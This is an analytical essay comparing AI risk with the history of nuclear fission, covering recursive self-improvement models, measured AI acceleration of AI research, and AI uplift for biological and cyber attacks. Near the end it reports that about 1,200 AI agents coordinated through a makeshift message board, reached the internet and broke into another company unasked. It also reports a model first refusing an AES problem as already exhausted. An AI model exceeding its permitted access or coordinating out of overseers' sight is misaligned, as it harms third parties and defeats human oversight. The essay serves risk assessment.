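The comparison is most useful for finding mistakes that people assessing AI might repeat, such as the physicists' delay in calculating how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Assessors can check whether anyone has recently tested the beliefs that reassure people now, perhaps that a model failed a test or that few actors own enough chips. A model that failed a test might pass with better tools and more attempts. Scarce chips limit who can train a model, but they don't stop others from copying it once it is trained.

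The history of fission is also a good reason not to treat calm among experts or the absence of a disaster as proof that AI is safe.

The comparison with nuclear technology cannot provide estimates of the probability that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, the number of years before it does, or the level of ability at which the danger starts. Those estimates have to come from evidence about AI systems and a specific harm. The differences between AI and nuclear technology also don't make AI safer, since a model that enabled an untrained person to start an epidemic would be dangerous regardless of them.

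## Whether AI has a counterpart to the chain reaction

AI's closest counterpart to a chain reaction is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. An exact counterpart would have a number like the multiplication factor k, with a value at which AI's behaviour suddenly changes. Economists and AI researchers use a similar number, r, but it works differently from k, and they disagree about its value.

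### Good, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. He argued that since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

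"Unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose a machine makes itself 10 points better on some scale, its new ability lets it gain another 5, and those let it gain 2.5. This is a chain reaction with k = 0.5. Because each gain is half the previous one, the machine will never gain more than 20 points in total.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied k to AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He compared each improvement an AI makes to itself to a fission, and used k for the average number of further improvements of similar size that it makes possible. He thought k would probably exceed 1, partly because human ancestors had evolved steadily better brains without any obvious sign of diminishing returns. But nobody had measured k for an AI, and evolution is a very different process from research.

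Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the classic reply in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone had an AI that was excellent at improving AI, people would already be using AIs that were mediocre at it, so research would speed up over years. He defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be extremely fast, since world output takes more than twenty years to double at recent growth rates.

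Christiano did not deny that there is a feedback loop, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would take hold suddenly within one project or gradually and in public view.

### A model of software progress

Researchers now mostly discuss the question with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = a × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. dA/dt is how fast A improves.
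- **E** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The higher it is, the more effort the next improvement takes.
- **a** is a constant that sets the overall speed.

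Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

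If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If r = 0.8 instead, the next doubling takes about 15% more time. The effect compounds over many doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The table's last row uses that paper's average of three estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

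| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 16 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 12 days | 1.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that in the last case, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

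The equation can't hold for all values of A. At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to less than three years however many doublings there are, so A would become infinite within that time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, and that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year. The 12-day doubling is also hard to reconcile with current practice, since a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could achieve it only by improving a model they have already trained, or by making training much quicker.

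### Estimates of r

In traditional industries, from farming to computer chips, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI software may be different. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for that outcome.

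The estimates behind the last row of the table come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1.

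These intervals understate the uncertainty because the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields and anyone whose employer keeps its work secret. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some software ideas work well only in very large models, so part of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to more chips. The average λ of 1.40 looks like a sign of this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas adding researchers usually makes each one less productive.

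Other errors push the estimate down. Most studies cover only the first stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as better tools for agents. The model also includes only the number of AI researchers, although a more capable one may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up from Forethought, objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader did not mind crude guesses, but worried that other people would take the formal presentation for evidence. Estimates of r could be misread in the same way. They make a value above 1 plausible, and perhaps more likely than not, but they are too rough to support a confident forecast.

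### Chips and experiments

A reactor loses neutrons through its surface, which weakens the chain reaction. The AI feedback loop can weaken too, because better software may produce less extra research than the model assumes. Chips are needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough spare chips for a thousand experiments, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

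Suppose that doubling A raises useful research effort by only 50%. E then grows as A^0.58, and progress speeds up only if 0.58 × r exceeds 1. An r of 1.39 would behave like

0.58 × 1.39 ≈ 0.81,

and progress would slow down.

Whether this happens depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they got the opposite result, with more of either input being little use without more of the other.

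The same data support both views, and which one is right depends on whether small, cheap experiments can show what will work in a huge model. If they can, chips matter less. Developers already extrapolate from small experiments for some purposes, but nobody outside the companies knows how far they can extrapolate.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. In biology, checking answers is slower and noisier.

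### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply r by the rise in research effort when models become more capable, and by the rise in capability when software becomes more efficient. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. This product is closer to a reactor's k than r alone, because k is also a product of several factors.

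The calculation measures capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The calculation sets r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, at 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each point then has to make research at least 15% more productive, so that doubling software efficiency roughly doubles research effort.

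Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The company's engineers guessed in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. The product of the three quantities is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56,

where 0.087 is the logarithm of that fourfold gain divided by 16, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be lower. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they believe it is getting stronger.

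Their conclusion depends heavily on r. Using the average estimate of 1.39 would raise the product to about 0.78. They also list an estimate that software efficiency now grows tenfold a year. If research effort were still tripling, that would make r about 2.1 and the product about 1.2. But effort has probably grown faster lately, which would make r lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The product is probably still below 1, but an outsider could defend a figure on either side of 1.

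### How much AI research AI now does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how the company's own staff use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour tasks, as measured by the time a person would need, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

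Results varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do.

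Other evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, eleven times as much as before, though running time measures activity, not progress. Staff complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The researchers interviewed credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

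Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company weights tasks by the time a person would need, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

The most direct evidence about pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident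 that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's public account also differed from its private one. In August the company stated publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the private version that a higher factor was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

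Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, uses the companies' own records to argue the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete in tests. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, these test-based estimates are 33 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete in real work, and 41 times the length at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing.

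Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust dates taken from test results. It does not show that r is low, since r describes what happens once AI does the research, however long that takes. METR's doubled pace doesn't show that r is high either, because in the model any increase in research effort speeds up progress, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, progress then slows again unless the effort keeps growing.

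The evidence so far partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. As Christiano expected, mediocre AI researchers came before excellent ones, and their effect was visible early enough for outsiders to measure it. But he also expected the wider economy to change early. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So far, AI has sped up AI research much more than most other work, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a project pulling ahead on its own. A sudden change after full automation also remains possible. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI was 20%.

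### Where r differs from k

Fermi's team could tell how close their pile was to a chain reaction before the reaction started. As they added layers of uranium and graphite, the neutron count rose predictably, and they could calculate k from it. Nobody can measure r this way yet, because AI does not do all the research. Researchers have to infer it from the past progress of human scientists, who had more chips to work with every year.

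The change at r = 1 is also much less sharp than the change at k = 1. Raising k from 0.99 to 1.01 removes the limit on the total number of fissions. With β = 1, the same change in r shortens the first ten doublings from about 46 months to 44, a difference no outsider would notice. An r below 1 is also much less reassuring than a k below 1. A reactor with k below 1 settles down, but in the model, AI software with r below 1 keeps improving without limit, though more and more slowly. At r = 0.8, it still becomes a thousand times as efficient in under eight years.

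r can change over time, unlike the number of neutrons from a fission. It must eventually fall below 1, since software cannot become more efficient forever, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing time, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing time, the whole would be only twice as efficient. The need to check AI's work could also slow progress. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, after a sign error undermined them, and revised fourteen others the same day.

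The two processes also run at very different speeds. In a bomb, each generation of fissions follows the last in about ten billionths of a second. A new generation of AI models takes months, so people have time to see the process speeding up and interrupt it. At high values of r, each generation would leave them less time than the one before.

The most important difference is that a fast enough chain reaction in uranium is itself the explosion, because each fission releases energy, whereas passing r = 1 would change only how fast AI improves. Showing that this would lead to destruction takes a further argument. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI might accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as writing efficient code, while improving much more slowly at everything else. A laboratory could then pass r = 1 and produce programs that train models very well but are little help to someone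 planning an epidemic.

Chan and colleagues make the further argument in several forms. New dangers could arrive faster than defences that depend on factories and people. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person. People who no longer do the research may also lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Third, one company or state could gain abilities that no rival or court could check.

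These arguments are plausible, and the Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for the one about oversight. But each depends on facts that r does not include, such as what the new models can do, who controls them and how quickly others respond. Fast progress could also help defenders, particularly in computer security, because software can often repair the systems that other software attacks.

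A company's policy threshold for automated research is also a separate matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### What would show r above or below 1

The clearest test would be to hold the number of people and chips constant and let only the software improve. With AI doing the research, r would be above 1 if progress kept speeding up and below 1 if each doubling took longer than the last. No company is likely to run this test on purpose, but a shortage of chips or electricity could create some of the same conditions. If growth in computing power stalled and software progress soon slowed too, the high estimates of r would seem to reflect the effect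 of adding chips.

Some evidence could come sooner:

- **Random trials inside companies.** Managers could give some teams more AI researchers and others more computing power. If the extra researchers achieved little without extra chips, experiments would be the bottleneck.
- **The gain from each new model.** If a rise of one point on Epoch AI's index regularly made research more than 15% more productive, the loop would be close to sustaining itself on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. A gain that stayed near 9% would count against it.
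- **How well small experiments predict large ones.** If their results often fail at full scale, r is probably lower than the historical data suggest.

Watching the doubling time alone would be slower. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the doubling time after three doublings would be about 3 months at r = 1.2 and about 7 months at r = 0.8. Current estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, which means a doubling time of 3.6 to 7.6 months. That uncertainty is as large as the difference between the two cases.

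AI companies hold most of the missing figures, including how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Nobody outside an AI company can repeat a measurement of r without these figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

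## Whether AI has made biological and cyber attacks easier

Outsiders can learn more about AI's role in attacks than about its role in AI research. Researchers can give some people an AI model and others only internet access, then compare what the two groups manage to do. Security companies also count the software flaws that attackers use.

Biological and cyber attacks are older than AI. Several states built biological weapons in the twentieth century, and hackers have broken into computers for decades. The three thresholds therefore have to measure what AI adds. AI crosses the possibility threshold if it can give attackers help they would otherwise lack. It crosses the capability threshold if one actor can use that help to carry out an attack that was beyond them before, and the access threshold if many actors can.

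By late 2026, AI had crossed the possibility and capability thresholds for some cyber attacks and was probably crossing the access threshold. For biological attacks, the evidence suggests that AI has crossed the possibility threshold, but nobody has publicly shown that it has crossed the other two.

### What it means to reach a policy threshold

A policy threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, a scale modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The third level, ASL-3, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and use them.

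OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, for example by giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing such harm. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels for each kind of harm, and sets lower alert thresholds that a model should reach first.

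| Date | Model | What the developer announced | What it had not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | That the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treatment as High in biology | That it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | An alert threshold reached for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | That it had reached the critical level itself |
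| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treatment as High in cybersecurity | That it could automate attacks from start to finish |

In each case the developer acted because it could not rule out the danger. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that several companies did the same in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

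A low score on a test of virus knowledge is good evidence that a model is safe, because a model that can't answer a graduate student's questions about viruses can't guide anyone through making one. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a virus takes more than answering questions. Once models began to match experts, many companies could no longer use these tests to rule out danger, but the high scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous.

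Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with the model averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic decided that this 2.5-fold increase was too large to dismiss, though the trial tested only written plans and did not show that participants could have carried them out.

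A company that fears a missed warning much more than a false alarm will strengthen its safeguards even when it thinks the danger unlikely. An announcement that a model has reached a policy threshold therefore depends as much on the company's caution as on the model's abilities. It also depends on which model the company tested and how hard it tried to bring out that model's full abilities.

### Biology on paper

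Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather. Experts write questions about laboratory problems, and the best models now often answer them better than other experts do. In red-teaming, specialists question a model, often one without its usual safeguards, and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can spot a subtle mistake that would ruin a plan, or advice that no textbook contains. But the results depend on the specialists' opinions, and developers publish few of the details, for good reason.

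Unlike the other two methods, an uplift trial measures what people can do with a model. It randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

Trials of written work have found large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On some tests, the novices with AI did about as well as human experts or better.

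The exception was a test of long-form virology, where novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, which is no real difference. This was only one of several tests, but long answers are presumably closer to a real project than short ones.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute also found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely as those using only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

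### Biology in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI blocked.

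The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but nobody taught them any techniques. Their five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus, and together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

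The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Some weaker evidence favoured AI, including the cell-growing task, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could instead slightly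 lower the success rate.

The contrast with the written trials probably has several causes. Some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy, are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models frequently made mistakes when asked to design pieces of DNA, and a novice often can't spot errors that an expert could. Many participants also used AI poorly. Four in ten never showed it a picture of their work, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

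The trial could understate the risk in late 2026. It used models from mid-2025, gave participants only four hours of training in how to use them, and lasted eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

Help with planning alone could still matter. Suppose that a project needs a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and that a novice has a 5% chance of the first and a 6% chance of the second. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

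0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3%.

If AI raises the first chance to 17% and doesn't change the second, the total becomes about 1%. Most attempts would still fail, but a thousand attempts would produce ten successes instead of three. These numbers are invented, and a real project has many more stages, but the example shows why AI can still make attacks more likely to succeed if it helps with written tests but has no measured effect in the laboratory.

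AI can therefore help with parts of the work, which is enough for the threshold of possibility. Nobody is publicly known to have used AI to carry out a biological attack that they could not have managed without it, so there is no direct evidence that AI has crossed the threshold of capability. The best evidence about access is the laboratory trial, which found no large gain for novices using models that are now well over a year old. The trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help trained biologists, who can recognise a model's mistakes.

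### Cyber attacks

A cyberattack is a piece of software, so a model's written answer can be the attack itself. The model can also test its own attempts. Turning written output into a working attack is therefore much easier in cybersecurity than in biology, where the difficulty of carrying out written instructions provides protection.

The AI Security Institute's report of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level security tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. The institute had also tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on.

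In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Skilled people have developed such exploits and broken into companies without AI, so these cases show only that AI can now do a good part of that work.

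Access to the strongest models can change overnight. In June, foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Sherman, 2026, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*). But many attacks do not require the strongest model. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to turn flaws that others have already published into working attacks (Greig, 2026, *Google*). This takes less skill than finding a new flaw, so it is the part of the work most likely to spread to many people.

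None of this shows that a small, untrained group could shut down a power grid. The 2026 figures mostly concern flaws in ordinary business and web software. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck, an American security company, recorded in the first half of the year were in systems for managing websites.

### A steady share of a growing number

Security researchers give each newly published software flaw a number in a public catalogue. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

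The growth exceeded professional forecasts. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) recounts that in the middle of the year, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security teams, expected roughly 66,000 flaws. The count passed that number in September.

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4% of the total. If that percentage holds steady, the number of exploited flaws still rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000, and 1,400 out of 100,000.

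The share of flaws that were exploited fell slightly between 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. The 1,363 recorded by mid-November 2026 are already 54% more than in all of 2025. During 2026, however, the share hardly changed while the total rose sharply. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives 495 exploited flaws and a share of 1.4% for the first half of the year, which implies a total of about 35,000. Subtracting these first-half figures from the November ones and dividing by the number of months between them gives monthly averages for the period since.

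| Period | Flaws published per month | Exploited flaws per month | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 5,900 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to 13 November 2026 | 14,500 | 194 | 1.3% |

If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, attackers began exploiting new flaws at more than twice the rate in the second half of the year as in the first, although the percentage fell slightly. Some of that rise may come from cataloguers adding old cases along with new ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, had listed only 674 exploited flaws for 2026 by the end of August, so most of the increase came within a few autumn weeks.

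Zero Day Clock's operators refuse to calculate the percentage of catalogued flaws that are exploited. More organisations may now give flaws a catalogue number, so the total may have grown partly for administrative reasons. This weakens any argument based on the percentage, including reassuring ones. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, but it doesn't measure harm, so a flaw in an obscure program on ten computers counts the same as one that let criminals into ten thousand companies.

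Google's much shorter list of exploited flaws shows a similar trend. Google recorded an average of 18 a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Zero-days rose less, from 8 a month to 11. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

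Attackers have also become faster by one measure. The median time from the publication of a flaw to the first evidence that someone had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But Garrity also found that attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost exactly as many as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. He concluded that AI's effect had been "real but modest" and that companies had exaggerated the danger.

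His conclusion was fair given his data, which ended in June, but the November figures make it harder to defend. Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument, since VulnCheck sells help deciding which flaws matter and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

### Codes that experts had already checked

Most of these flaws are programmers' mistakes. In July, Anthropic published evidence that AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in the field, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

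The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million.

Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk. Experts have also broken proposed standards without AI, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on an ordinary laptop. But a nonspecialist with an AI model could now do this kind of work in days.

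A second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions to learn how much safety margin it has. Claude made the best known attack of one type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still completely impractical and does not affect the full cipher.

The model's first response to the AES problem was a refusal, on the grounds that the existing work had been studied too thoroughly for anyone to improve on it. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Physicists in 1939 had dismissed a uranium-235 bomb in much the same way. An evaluator who stopped at the model's first response would have underestimated what it could do.

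Two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES result, which the model had found in a week. Anthropic expects cryptographers to run short of time for such checks, as software maintainers already have.

### The defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. This worked well for HAWK, whose designers heard about the attack from Anthropic in June, before anyone depended on the scheme. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity traced, or 1.3%, so these flaws seem no more attractive to them than others.

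Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviews Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. By 9 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, or about one fix for every 800 findings. The true number of fixes may be higher, since maintainers don't always report back. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

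Publishing a flaw helps defenders who update at once, but it can also help attackers before everyone else has installed the repair. Early in 2026 an AI agent working for security researchers found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week it saw five more groups.

Some institutions have changed their rules in response. In June the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal departments to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers can help with them, though they still accept reports of serious flaws in private.

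Formal verification could help more in the long run. Programmers state exactly what a program must never do, then prove mathematically that no input can make it do so. Another program checks every step of the proof. The best-known example, the core of an operating system called seL4, took about 20 person-years of skilled work for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so hardly anyone has copied it. AI models can now write such proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects false proofs. The method does not protect against dangers the programmers forgot to rule out, or help with old equipment that nobody maintains.

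Faster discovery of flaws therefore probably favours defenders when software is new and well maintained, and attackers otherwise. Garrity thinks giving defenders the best models helps them more than it helps attackers. That seems plausible for large software companies, but a hospital that updates its computers twice a year can stay exposed for months after someone finds a flaw.

### One measurement in 1939, many partial tests now

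Szilard and Zinn needed only an afternoon to settle whether fission releases neutrons, because they would have seen almost nothing if it did not.

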